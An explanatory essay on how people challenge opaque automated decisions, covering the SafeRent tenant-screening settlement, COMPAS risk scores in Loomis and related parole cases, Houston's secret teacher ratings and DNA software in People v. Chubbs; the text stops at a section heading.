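# Contesting AI decisions: whether the right to challenge an opaque system finds its hidden faults

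## What a person needs in order to challenge a decision

Courts, government agencies, landlords and lenders use software to help them make decisions about people, such as whom to release from prison, whose benefits to stop and who may rent a flat. Some of these systems are statistical models trained on past cases, and many are conventional programs with hand-written rules. The people affected often have a legal right to dispute the result, but contestability also requires that they be able, in practice, to challenge a decision and get it corrected if it is wrong. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations to the US government, treats contestability as a condition of fairness and adds that challenges can reveal errors that run through a whole system. How often they do so depends on how far people are able to pursue them.

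### From refusal to remedy

In the spring of 2021, Mary Louis applied for a flat at Granada Highlands, a complex in Malden, Massachusetts. Her housing voucher, a federal subsidy that the housing authority pays directly to the landlord, covered about 69% of her rent. On 27 May, the managing company emailed her to say that a screening service had turned her down because her SafeRent score was too low. SafeRent Solutions sells landlords a score between 200 and 800 for each applicant, and the landlord chooses the cut-off with the firm's advice. Most of these details come from her side's court filing, the *Amended Complaint* (2022), published by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC).

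Before Louis could challenge the score, she had to understand that it had decided her application. The email named SafeRent, but the complex's manager had told her earlier that her credit would not be a problem, and Louis took the refusal as a personal betrayal. According to the housing magazine Shelterforce (2025), months passed before a legal aid lawyer explained the tenant screening service's role to her.

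She also lacked reasons for the decision. SafeRent discloses the types of data it uses, including credit bureau records, bankruptcies, overdue accounts and evictions, but not how much each one counts. Her landlord could not have given her the reasons either. The management of another property that used the scores told a legal aid office that it never knew why an applicant had failed, only that the score was too low.

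Louis offered two landlords' references to show that she had paid her rent on time or early for sixteen years, but she had no evidence about how SafeRent had worked out her score or how other voucher holders fared. On 6 July the company replied that "we do not accept appeals" and suggested that she apply again when she expected a different result.

At this point a person needs an expert who can say what is wrong with the system, not only with the outcome. Louis found lawyers at a legal aid office, the NCLC and a large class-action firm. They put together the complaint without anyone inspecting the model, using SafeRent's sales material, an exhibit from an earlier trial in Connecticut and published statistics on credit scores. Few people get that much help. Landau and colleagues note that many affected people cannot afford a lawyer and that free legal services have very little capacity.

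The lawyers then needed a forum, which was federal court, and a rule that SafeRent could have broken. SafeRent argued that it only supplied a score and that landlords made the decision. In July 2023, the judge let most of the case go ahead and held that housing discrimination law applied to the screening company too (NCLC, *Louis et al v. Saferent Solutions, LLC et al*). Under that law's "disparate impact" rule, a practice can be unlawful if it falls more heavily on a protected group and no business need justifies it. The plaintiffs would have had to prove that their facts were more likely true than not, as in other American civil suits.

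They never had to, because the parties settled. Bedayn (2024), in *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case*, reports that SafeRent admitted no fault but agreed to stop showing scores for applicants with vouchers and to have an outside body acceptable to the plaintiffs validate any new score. According to the law firm Cohen Milstein, the terms apply nationwide for five years. Louis did not get the flat. Her son had found her another one through Facebook, in a worse area and for $200 a month more.

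### Five places to fail

Her case took three and a half years and could have died at any stage. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, sorts the ways in which a challenge to an algorithm fails into five:

1. Opacity. The person does not know why the decision went against her, as when an employer's software rejects an application and gives no reason.
2. Explanation without evidence. A lender tells an applicant that her credit history is insufficient. She understands this perfectly well and still cannot check whether the lender read her history correctly or treated similar applicants the same way.
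3. Evidence without a forum. Louis's references met this fate. So, it seems, did the record of Calvin Alexander, a Louisiana prisoner who had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and kept a clean disciplinary file. ProPublica reported in 2025 that the state's risk score takes no account of such efforts and measures only things a prisoner cannot change.
4. A forum without standards. Social media platforms let users appeal when a moderator removes a post, but the reviewers publish no criteria and follow no precedents, so nobody can say what a good appeal would contain.
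5. Standards without remedies. A credit bureau agrees that it made an error and leaves the record as it was.

Laws that require explanations entitle people to the reasons for a decision. Stewart argues that being able to check the decision deserves more attention. He uses the term "evidence access" for access to the inputs, outputs, logic, comparable cases or test runs that a person needs to do this. In his collection of 168 legal disputes, challengers without evidence access almost never won, though he warns that those with weak cases may also be the ones who fail to obtain it.

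A challenger with evidence can check whether the inputs were right, compare her case with similar ones, and test how changing an input affects the result. A prisoner in New York did all three without a formal right to any of them. Rebecca Wexler, then a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society, described his case in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017).

Glenn Rodríguez had served twenty-six years for his part in a fatal robbery committed when he was sixteen. In July 2016 the parole board denied him release, citing a high score for prison misconduct from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment program. Rodríguez had gone ten years without a disciplinary infraction, but when he checked his form, he found that the evaluator had answered "yes" to question 19, which asks whether the person appears to have notable disciplinary issues. Verifying the answer proved little by itself, because the company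 kept the weights secret and question 19 might not have affected his score. But after so long in prison, he knew men who would show him their own forms. One form matched his in everything except question 19. Then the prison reassessed another man and changed only that answer, from "yes" to "no", and his score dropped from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale.

This is about as good as evidence from outside a secret program gets, and it persuaded the official responsible, who agreed in writing that the answer should change, but nobody changed it. Rodríguez filed a grievance and went back before the board in January 2017 with the same high score. He won parole anyway because the commissioners were impressed by how young he had been and what he had done since. His case is a clear example of a standard without a remedy. He was also lucky to have the evidence, because most people who receive a score do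 not live among others who have the same form and are willing to share it. Stewart would give people a right to submit altered inputs to the system and see the results, so that they would not have to rely on such luck.

### Four kinds of fault

Rodríguez found a wrong input. The program may have worked exactly as designed, but somebody had entered a false answer. This is the kind of fault that people can catch most easily by challenging a decision, since they usually know the facts of their own lives best.

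A coding error is a mistake in the program that keeps it from carrying out its design. Michigan's automated fraud detector for unemployment benefits is a likely example. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) cites warnings that the detector could not read large parts of the records carried over from an older system. It accused nearly 40,000 people of fraud, with an error rate of 93%, although the warnings do not establish how many of those errors came from the unread records. Someone falsely accused by such a system can often disprove the accusation, but she cannot tell whether it came from a coding error, a bad rule or a clerk's mistake.

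When a program's makers change its method without disclosing it, the program works as they intend but not as they have told everyone else it works. Wexler mentions one such change in New York City's DNA software, which came out when a judge ordered the city to give a defendant the source code, the human-readable instructions from which a program is built. Checking the program's inputs would not have revealed the change.

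The remaining fault is a misaligned objective, which means that a system pursues or computes something other than what its makers or users intend, even with correct inputs and code without bugs. SafeRent advertised its score as a measure of how well an applicant would perform as a tenant: paying on time, looking after the property and staying longer. According to the complaint, the score relied heavily on credit histories, and credit scores are designed to predict whether a borrower will fall ninety days behind on a loan. It also left out vouchers, which in Massachusetts pay on average more than 73% of the rent, and a larger share if the tenant loses her job. If the plaintiffs are right, the score for voucher holders was closer to a forecast of missed payments on debts such as store cards than to the forecast of unpaid rent that landlords thought they were buying.

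This fault is the hardest to notice from a single case. Checking the data reveals no error, because Louis's debts were real. Comparing similar applicants doesn't reveal the fault either, because other voucher holders with store-card debt get the same low scores, which looks like consistency. A single bad result also proves little. Landau and colleagues point out that a probabilistic tool produces some errors even when everyone does everything right, so an applicant who would have paid her rent may be one of the expected errors. And there is usually no way to tell whether the score was wrong, because a landlord who turns an applicant away never learns whether she would have paid.

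The complaint happens to include one case in which a rejected applicant's later payment record is known. Louis's co-plaintiff Monica Douglas, who also had a voucher and a low score, eventually moved into the building that had first refused her, and by the time of the filing she had paid every month on time. Her case alone is only an anecdote, but comparing the payment records of a few thousand tenants like her with their scores would test the system's objective. Only a company or a regulator could run that test.

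Somebody who sees many cases may notice a fault earlier. A third plaintiff, a community agency in Somerville, helps people with vouchers look for housing. Its staff kept meeting clients who had been refused and who had excellent records as tenants but debts on store cards. The agency could see a pattern that was hidden from clients who each knew about only one refusal. The reviewer still has to be willing to consider that pattern. *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (2024), by Landau's group, proposes that a person contesting an official decision should be free to raise any factor relevant to the legal standard, including those the program leaves out. Without such a rule, a reviewer who only checks that the program ran properly will uphold a misaligned score every time.

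### Putting right one case, or all of them

Douglas got into her building by appealing to the manager, whereas Louis filed a lawsuit. The manager rejected Douglas's first appeal, in which she explained an old eviction and mentioned twenty-six good years with a previous landlord. She then wrote a second appeal with a local housing group, City Life/Vida Urbana, and the manager relented. This was individual correction, which changed the decision for one person but left the next applicant with a voucher facing the same score. System correction repairs the fault for everyone it affects, including those who never complained. Louis obtained much of that for voucher holders across the country, but her own refusal was not reversed. Either kind of correction can happen without the other, so a high rate of successful appeals doesn't prove that anyone has fixed the system.

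American constitutional law mainly addresses the individual side. Louis had to rely on housing and consumer law because her opponents were private companies. When a government body makes the decision, the constitution also requires procedural due process. The state may not take away a person's liberty or property, including benefits to which a statute entitles them, without a fair procedure. At a minimum, the person must have a chance to be heard "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner".

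The standard test for how much procedure is enough comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had drawn disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, consulted his doctor and a psychiatrist, and told him by letter that it thought his disability had ended. He disputed this in writing, but the payments stopped. He sued, arguing that he was owed a hearing before the payments ended and not only afterwards. In its opinion, reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), the Court weighed three things: what the person stands to lose; how likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong decision, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk; and how much government money and effort the safeguard would take.

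Eldridge lost on all three factors. Disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so the Court expected a wrongful cut to hurt a recipient less than it would hurt someone on welfare. The agency's decision rested on doctors' reports, which a hearing would seldom improve, and hearings for everybody would be expensive. But the Court also relied on claimants being able to see, before their payments stopped, all the information the agency had used. Claimants cannot inspect a secret scoring formula, so part of the argument for doing without a hearing no longer applies.

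The test is also hard to apply to software. It requires judges to weigh the risk of error, but Ho and colleagues observe that an agency that has never evaluated its system cannot estimate that risk. They add that judges apply the three factors to one set of facts at a time, while a small change to an automated tool can alter thousands or millions of decisions. Garrett (2025) finds in *Artificial Intelligence and Procedural Due Process* that judges have nonetheless begun to enforce due process rights against automated decisions.

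### Affected people as detectors

The people a system is used on bring cases that its developers didn't think to test, and each of them knows things about her own situation that no test set contains. Affected people may therefore independently detect faults that testing missed. Landau and colleagues come close to this hypothesis when they advise agencies to monitor the number and nature of challenges, because a high rate may point to a flaw in the system.

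If each affected person has a probability *p* of spotting a fault, and they spot it independently, the chance that at least one of *n* people does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a thousand and 5,000 people, that chance is more than 99%. But *p* may be practically zero for a fault that is invisible from inside a single case, and then no number of people will help. People who all receive the same uninformative letter are also not independent, because whatever hides the fault from one of them hides it from the rest. Even when someone does spot a fault, this achieves nothing until somebody with the power to repair the system believes the report.

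Ho and colleagues write that individual appeals probably do little for the accuracy of a system as a whole, and they want agencies to measure error directly. Their main example is Michigan. In the federal lawsuit over the state's fraud detector, the court refused to let the victims sue as a class, which left four plaintiffs, and the case came to depend on the wording of the notices they had received. The court hardly considered how the detector worked or who had supervised it. A state court did eventually hold that the use of untested automated decisions had violated Michigan's constitution. In *System Errors and Due Process* (2025), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Garrett complains more broadly that judges "do not normally act like systems administrators" and that agencies have little incentive to audit themselves.

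The hypothesis gains support when a person contesting her own case exposes a hidden method or a wrong objective that the makers' tests had missed, and the discovery leads to a repair for others. Exposing wrong inputs counts for much less, since people can do that without learning anything about the system. The hypothesis loses support when a fault harmed thousands of people who had a right to complain but came out only because an auditor or a researcher obtained the data in bulk, or when repeated appeals succeeded but the system did not change. Louis's case falls in between, because her challenge changed the product, but SafeRent conceded nothing and no court ruled on whether the score predicted what landlords bought it to predict.

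## State v. Loomis and the Houston teachers: two courts on scores that cannot be checked

SafeRent settled before any judge had to decide whether people must accept a score whose formula they cannot see. Two American courts faced that question in cases where public authorities had used such scores, and they reached different conclusions. In July 2016 Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider a secret risk score when sentencing people. In May 2017 a federal judge in Houston found that teachers who could lose their jobs over a secret rating had a constitutional claim strong enough to go to trial.

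### Six years in prison, five under supervision

The facts of the first case come from the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors in La Crosse County charged Eric Loomis with five offences because they believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis said he had driven the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three, but the plea agreement still allowed the judge to consider them.

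Before sentencing Loomis, the judge received a background report with an assessment from COMPAS, the program that also scored Glenn Rodríguez in New York. Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders, and Wisconsin's department adopted it statewide in 2012. The program draws on a person's criminal file and an interview, and it displays three risks as bars on a scale from one to ten: misconduct before trial, reoffending in general, and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The background report also warned against using the scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to send someone to prison.

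The prosecutor urged the judge, Scott Horne, to use the risk scores anyway. Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to eleven years, six in confinement and five under supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half.

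Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that Northpointe's secrecy kept him from checking the score's accuracy, that the score described groups of offenders and not him, and that it took his gender into account. The opinion records no request for the source code. The *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (2015), by his lawyer, Rosenberg, attacked the "use and consideration" of the assessment at sentencing. Disclosing the formula would not have satisfied that objection, because Loomis's position was that no judge should consult COMPAS at sentencing.

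Loomis did bring an expert, the forensic psychologist David Thompson, who testified that COMPAS was the wrong tool for deciding on prison. He said judges knew very little about how it reached its results, not even whether it was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Horne replied that he would have passed exactly the same sentence without the score. Loomis's lawyer later conceded to the state's highest court that he would not be challenging the sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS.

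### Why the score survived

Defendants in Wisconsin have a due process right to a sentence based on accurate information, which includes a right to read and correct the background report. Defendants won the two earlier cases that established this. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), a judge sentenced a man to death based partly on confidential pages that the defence never saw. In *State v. Skaff* (1989), a Wisconsin judge refused to let a defendant read his report. Loomis compared the secret formula to those hidden pages.

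The Wisconsin Supreme Court thought the comparison was imperfect because Horne had seen no more of the assessment than Loomis had. Both had a copy that listed 21 questions with their answers, such as how many times police had arrested Loomis (12) and how many times he had gone back into custody while on parole (five or more). Loomis could check these answers against his record and point to other facts that made the scores look wrong.

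The justices partly accepted Loomis's second argument. They wrote that a sentence determined by a score based on group data might well violate due process. But Horne had given other reasons for Loomis's sentence, and they concluded that he had put little or no weight on COMPAS.

The court also accepted the use of gender, reasoning that men reoffend more often than women and that a tool that ignored this would misjudge both. No one in the case knew for certain how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it scored everyone alike and then compared men with men and women with women. The court ruled that gender made the scores more accurate, but it did not establish which account was correct.

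The justices attached conditions to their approval. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, may not treat it as decisive on whether a person can live safely under supervision, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every background report with a COMPAS score must also carry a written warning to judges that Northpointe keeps the formula secret and did not develop the program for sentencing, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, that some studies suggest the program rates too many minority offenders as high risk, and that nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.

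These conditions fit the case badly, because Horne had named the risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation, which meant deciding to imprison Loomis. The court avoided this conflict by relying on Horne's later assurance that the score had made no difference. He may have been right, since his other reasons were substantial. But a judge who has seen a score cannot decide the case again without having seen it, and a defendant has no way to test the judge's assurance.

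The court held without dissent that Loomis had a fair chance to dispute his score, but two justices wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained that the justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers at oral argument how COMPAS worked and had got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief about its program, and the court had turned it down without giving a reason. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. She would have required every sentencing judge to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

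### What correct answers leave open

The strength of the ruling depends on how much a person can learn about a score by checking the answers that went into it. Northpointe publishes the general form of its violence score, which Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, reproduces. The program multiplies each item by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁ × age + *w*₂ × age at arrest + *w*₃ × history of violence + *w*₄ × vocation and education + *w*₅ × history of noncompliance

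The company does not disclose the weights, so a defendant can confirm that every item is correct and still not know how much his age affected the total, or whether it should have counted at all.

The program then ranks the person's total against a "norm group" of other offenders and reports which tenth of that group he falls into. An 8 means that his total is higher than those of about 70% of the group, though a judge looking at a bar chart could easily misread it as an 80% chance of reoffending. According to Freeman, Northpointe assembled the norm group from more than 30,000 assessments made in 2004 and 2005 at prisons, jails and probation offices around the country. If most people in such a group pose little risk of violence, someone whose own risk is modest will rank near the top. The score's meaning therefore depends on which population the program was using. Thompson had raised that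 question, and Loomis could not answer it from his list of 21 answers.

Rodríguez found a false answer about disciplinary issues on his form, as the Wisconsin justices said a defendant could. Only another prisoner's reassessment, in which the score fell from 8 to 1, showed him that question 19 mattered. Comparing two forms that differ in a single answer isolates the effect of that answer, but only for a person with that profile. The result is a rank, so the same change in the total may move one man seven places and another man one.

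Rodríguez still could not tell whether question 19 deserved so much influence. To find out, he would have needed data on the later conduct of many prisoners, some with a "yes" on that question and some with a "no". His form also could not show whether a prediction of misconduct in prison is of much use to a parole board in judging how a man will behave after release.

Some answers are also harder to check than others. The court's examples from Loomis's form were counts of arrests and returns to custody, which appear in public records. But Question 19 asks for an evaluator's impression, which can be unfair without being provably false. The Wisconsin Supreme Court discussed a 2007 study for California's prison system that found no sound evidence that different evaluators would rate the same person alike on COMPAS.

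Freeman argues that the court misread its own precedents. In *Skaff*, the judges objected that the defendant had no means of checking whether the background report was accurate; they did not ask whether it was. The Wisconsin justices wrote that Loomis could verify his assessment "to the extent" that it rested on his answers and his public record. Freeman replies that Northpointe conceals how much it rests on them. Her argument is the stronger one here. Giving the judge and the defendant the same incomplete document is fairer than hiding it from one of them, but it leaves them equally ignorant and does not make the sentence more accurate.

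Validation studies, which test a method on cases whose outcomes are known, can partly fill the gap. They usually report the probability that a person who went on to reoffend had a higher score than a person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 0.70 to 0.75 counts as moderate to good, and 1 is perfect. A second California study, in 2010, concluded that COMPAS was reliable and found that the general score reached 0.70, while the violence score fell short. A New York study was also favourable. Such studies are much more informative about the weights and the comparison group than a defendant's answers are, but they describe average performance, and in 2016 Wisconsin had not completed one of its own. The justices declined to judge the research. Loomis had also argued that COMPAS would fail an admissibility hearing, at which a judge decides whether a scientific method is reliable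 or accepted enough to be used as evidence. The court did not take up that argument, because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

Freeman is just as critical of the written warnings. She cites the proverb that one cannot unring a bell, and research on automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's answer even when they have reason not to. Her evidence is suggestive at best, because none of the studies she describes gave risk scores to judges. One of her examples is a fire drill in which people followed a robot away from the marked exits. But the court had no evidence that its warnings would work, and it set up no way to find out. The corrections department at least expected its own staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases. The justices likewise asked judges to use their discretion, but didn't ask anyone to count how often judges disagreed with the scores.

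### Arguments over the secrecy

Freeman would keep COMPAS out of sentencing until researchers have studied it extensively and looked for ways to correct its bias. If courts use it anyway, she wants Northpointe to open its source code to defendants and their experts, or at least to an independent auditor. She admits that opening the code would not fix a biased formula and would only let people find the bias and argue about it.

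Chan (2024), in *The Weaponization of Trade Secret Law*, makes a narrower proposal that would let companies keep their algorithms secret but not the data used to build them, the scores they produce or the figures on their accuracy. She derives this from *Tabor v. Hoffman*, an 1889 New York case about a pump. The court protected the inventor's secret patterns, from which he made the parts. But because he had put the pump on the market, competitors were free to buy one, take it apart and work out the patterns. Chan concludes that the law protects a secret because it is hard to work out, and that the materials needed to work it out must stay available. For a risk score, those materials are the input records and the resulting scores.

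Her main example is an analysis of COMPAS that ProPublica published in May 2016. The reporters used public records requests to get the scores of more than 11,000 defendants in Florida, and compared them with what those people did afterwards. The general score was right a little under 64% of the time. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of the Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of the white defendants.

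Northpointe rejected the conclusion and maintained that its scores were unbiased. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a score can be equally accurate for both groups from the judge's point of view and still be unfair from the defendant's. For example, when one group has a higher rate of recorded reoffending, a score that is equally reliable for everyone will usually flag more of that group's members, including more of those who would not have reoffended. Whether that is a fault depends on what one thinks the score should do.

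Neither side could have had this argument from Loomis's file alone, because the pattern appears only across thousands of cases. Reporters needed bulk data to find it, which counts against the idea that people can detect such faults by contesting their own decisions. ProPublica published its analysis seven weeks before the ruling, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court cited it as a reason for one of its warnings. Chan wrongly writes that the findings came out after the ruling, and suggests that Loomis might have won if he had had them. The opinion also records no request from Loomis for access to the algorithm, though Chan says the court refused him access. The case therefore does not settle whether a defendant who asks for the formula can have it.

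Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and her colleagues argue that openly published formulas predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS does. Justice Abrahamson had cited a study with a similar finding, in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests performed as well as COMPAS. If that is right, courts could insist on a formula that everybody can read without losing accuracy, and the secrecy does not benefit the public.

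The best defence of the ruling is the justices' own point that, without such tools, much in criminal justice comes down to a judge's intuition or an official's habits. A judge's hunch that a man is dangerous also depends on factors that nobody else can inspect, and nobody has validated it on 30,000 people. Indiana's Supreme Court made a similar case in 2010 for letting judges see risk assessments. In *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, equivant, the company behind COMPAS, stresses that the decision was unanimous and that the score had not determined the outcome. These are good reasons to let judges see a score, but they don't justify keeping its formula secret. If Rudin is right, a state could have the benefits of prediction without buying a formula that its own judges cannot examine.

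### Parole applicants get a look at the models

In 2017 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal, which left the ruling in force in Wisconsin but not binding on any other state. A lawsuit in New York has since examined COMPAS in more depth than his did. The plaintiffs were serving life sentences for crimes committed as minors, and the parole board had refused to release them. They argue that the board must assess each of them individually and consider how young they were, and that it relies on COMPAS without knowing how the program treats youth.

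One of them, L'Mani Delima, was convicted at thirteen. By twenty-six, the parole board had turned him down three times, and COMPAS gave him a high score for the risk of a violent felony. The lawsuit alleges that the program sometimes counts youth against a person. If it does, the score would contradict the principle he says the board must apply, even if every answer on his form were correct. He could discover this only by seeing the program's weights.

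In February 2021 the court ordered Northpointe to hand over the norm group data and the regression models behind its two recidivism scores. A protective order restricted use of the material to that case. Only eight named lawyers could read it, and they could not discuss it with their clients.

The plaintiffs wanted Rudin as their expert, and Northpointe objected. She had said publicly that the company should be put out of business, and it claimed that giving her access would threaten its existence. She had also spent years trying and failing to work out the formula from outside, which suggests that the input and output data Chan would make public are of limited use for this. In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York granted her access. The judge found her review "paramount" to the plaintiffs' case and saw little risk to the company, since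 she had never worked for a competitor and had agreed to delete the files afterwards.

The decision weakens the assumption that a court must choose between protecting a company's secrets and letting a person challenge the score. But unlike Loomis, these plaintiffs had brought a civil suit, in which each side can demand relevant material from the other and from outside companies, and they asked for the models. Northpointe also had a fair point about relevance, because all the named plaintiffs except Delima had favourable COMPAS scores when the board refused them, so the program can hardly explain most of those refusals.

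The order gives the plaintiffs access to evidence but limits what anyone else can gain from it. If Rudin finds a fault, she may use it in this case, but she may not publish the models or warn defendants in other states about their contents. A wider fix would have to come from a judgment, a settlement or the company itself. The lawsuit began in March 2018, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Flores v. Stanford* page lists it as ongoing.

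### Houston's secret ratings

The Houston school district began rating its teachers by their pupils' test results in the 2011–12 school year. It bought the ratings from SAS, a software company, whose system is called EVAAS. The idea behind such "value-added" ratings is to measure how much a teacher's pupils improve on standardized tests and to compare this with the average improvement across the state. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) describes the last step of the calculation:

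Teacher Gain Index = value-added score ÷ standard error

The standard error measures how far the estimate may be off by chance. An index between −1 and 1 meant no detectable difference from the average, and an index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories, "well below".

The index therefore depends on both the size of a shortfall and the precision of the estimate. Suppose two teachers' pupils both fall three points short of the expected growth. If the standard error is 1.4 for one teacher and 1.6 for the other, their indices are about −2.1 and −1.9, and only the first teacher is placed in the bottom category. The company has a more precise estimate for her, perhaps because she has taught more pupils, but she has not taught any worse.

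From 2012 to 2014, the scores made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district made low value-added results an official ground for not renewing a contract, and it aimed for at least 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective to leave. It never came close to that goal, but 20% to 25% of them left in each of three successive years. Nine teachers and their union, which had more than 6,000 members, sued to stop the district from using the scores to end contracts.

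SAS treated its software as a trade secret and would not show it even to the district. The district admitted that it had neither checked the scores nor hired anyone else to check them, and that a teacher could not recalculate her own score. The teachers' expert could not recalculate the scores either, although he had been given far more access to the code than any teacher would get.

A teacher who found a mistake could not get it fixed promptly. The district explained in a list of frequently asked questions that correcting one teacher's data would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's results. It had told its staff that it would not do that. Judge Stephen Smith called the system a house of cards. Each score depended on all the others, so a teacher would need the data behind every score to be sure of her own.

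The Constitution protected the teachers' jobs during their contracts, and courts in that region had long required schools to explain a dismissal in enough detail for the teacher to show any error. Smith found the closest precedent in *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982). The government had dismissed two air traffic controllers after laboratory tests found cocaine in their urine, and the laboratory had then destroyed the samples. The controllers knew how the tests worked and could question the laboratory's director, but they won because they could not have the samples retested. Smith held that the teachers were likewise entitled to test their scores for themselves. He thought their position was even stronger because experts agree on how to detect cocaine but not on how to measure good teaching.

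The district argued that the constitution did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business. Smith agreed, but said that SAS's secrets did not entitle the district to violate its employees' rights. He reasoned that if a public body cannot give people due process while using a secret formula, it must stop using the formula for that purpose, and the company can keep its secret. He refused to dismiss the teachers' due process claim before trial.

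Smith dismissed the teachers' other claims, including the claim that value-added ratings do not measure effective teaching. The teachers argued that the ratings were biased against teachers of certain kinds of classes, fluctuated from year to year, changed with the choice of test or model, and disagreed with other measures of a teacher's work. Smith was willing to assume that all this was true, but he dismissed the claim because the constitution required only that the ratings bear some rational relation to the district's goal, and it "allows governments to use blunt tools". One of the teachers' own experts had conceded that the scores correlate with effectiveness, if effectiveness means raising test results.

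Smith distinguished the complaint that scores were miscalculated from the complaint that they did not measure effectiveness. He considered a score accurate if SAS had correctly applied its own method to the right data. The surviving claim therefore covered wrong inputs and coding errors, and the teachers had no constitutional remedy for a misaligned objective unless it was so misaligned as to be irrational.

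The teachers also alleged that supervisors had to bring their classroom observations into line with the value-added ratings. The district denied this, and the judge found the evidence disputed. If the allegation was true, the practice did more damage than an unfair mark, because it erased one of the few signs that the software might be measuring the wrong thing, which is disagreement from a supervisor who has watched the teacher at work.

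### Why the judges disagreed

Smith cited the Wisconsin decision in a footnote as a case about a score that had not determined the outcome, which is the clearest difference between the two cases. Horne said his sentence did not depend on the score and pointed to his other reasons, and Loomis's lawyer accepted that those reasons could support the sentence. Houston's school board, by contrast, had included the score in its grounds for dismissal. When the district argued that a hearing officer was free to ignore the score, Smith replied that this "beggars belief".

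The two courts also started from different precedents. The Wisconsin justices, following *Skaff*, asked whether Loomis had seen what the judge saw, and he had. Smith relied on *Banks* and asked whether the teachers could recompute their scores, which they could not. If each court had used the other's test, both cases might have gone the other way. Loomis could not recompute his score, and the teachers had seen the same ratings as the district, which did not have the formula either.

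Smith emphasized that each teacher's score depended on everyone else's. COMPAS has a milder form of this problem, because it ranks a defendant against a norm group that he cannot inspect, but the Wisconsin justices thought a warning was enough. The stage of the proceedings also mattered. Smith had to read the evidence in the teachers' favour and decide only whether they deserved a trial, while Loomis was trying to overturn a sentence already imposed and had to show that the judge had actually relied on something improper.

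The Houston case never went to trial, and Education Week (2017) reported a settlement in October 2017. The district had already let its contract with SAS lapse in 2016, though it was still considering value-added ratings for the future. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the national union, the settlement in practice ended the use of value-added scores to dismiss Houston's teachers, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the standard that Smith had set. This protected every teacher in the district, including those who had never complained, but it removed the score without finding out what was wrong with it. One of the plaintiffs, Daniel Santos, was an award-winning sixth-grade teacher whom EVAAS had rated ineffective. Nobody established whether SAS had miscalculated his score, whether chance had lowered it, or whether it correctly measured something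 other than good teaching.

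## People v. Chubbs and the trade-secret privilege

Judge Smith's ruling let SAS keep its formula secret as long as Houston stopped using it to dismiss people. In August 2014, a trial judge in Los Angeles County had given the prosecutors in a murder case a similar choice between handing over the source code of their DNA software and doing without its results. Less than five months later, an appeal court overruled him, relying on the trade-secret privilege, a rule of evidence that lets the owner of commercial secrets refuse to disclose them in court.

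### From one in 10,000 to 1.62 quintillion

In December 1977, someone strangled a seventeen-year-old mother in her flat in Long Beach. The California Court of Appeal's *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015) recounts how a laboratory called Sorenson Forensics tested old swabs from the body in 2011 and found DNA from three people, including sperm from an unidentified man. Police arrested Martell Chubbs in August 2012, and Sorenson matched his DNA profile to the unidentified man's. The laboratory estimated that about one in 10,000 African Americans would have that profile.

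While preparing for trial, the prosecutors sent the victim's slide to Cybergenetics, a company in Pittsburgh. Its program, TrueAllele, does probabilistic genotyping, which means that it uses statistical models to judge whether a person's DNA is in a mixed or very small sample. The result is a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the data if he did not

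Mark Perlin, who created TrueAllele and owns the company, reported a ratio of 1.62 quintillion for Chubbs. In a simple case, a profile shared by one person in 10,000 gives a ratio of 10,000, so Perlin's evidence was about 160 trillion times as strong as Sorenson's. A gap this large gave the defence good reason to ask how Perlin calculated his figure, even though one method may get more information out of a sample than another.

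Slides by Cybergenetics (2022) list nine results for the Chubbs data, from various methods and programs. The lowest ratio is 10,000 and the highest is TrueAllele's. Two versions of one rival program differ by a factor of more than a thousand. All nine results implicate Chubbs, so the comparison gives no reason to think he is innocent, but it shows how much the ratio depends on modelling choices. Nobody has a correct answer to compare the ratio with for a real crime sample.

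### An encrypted copy

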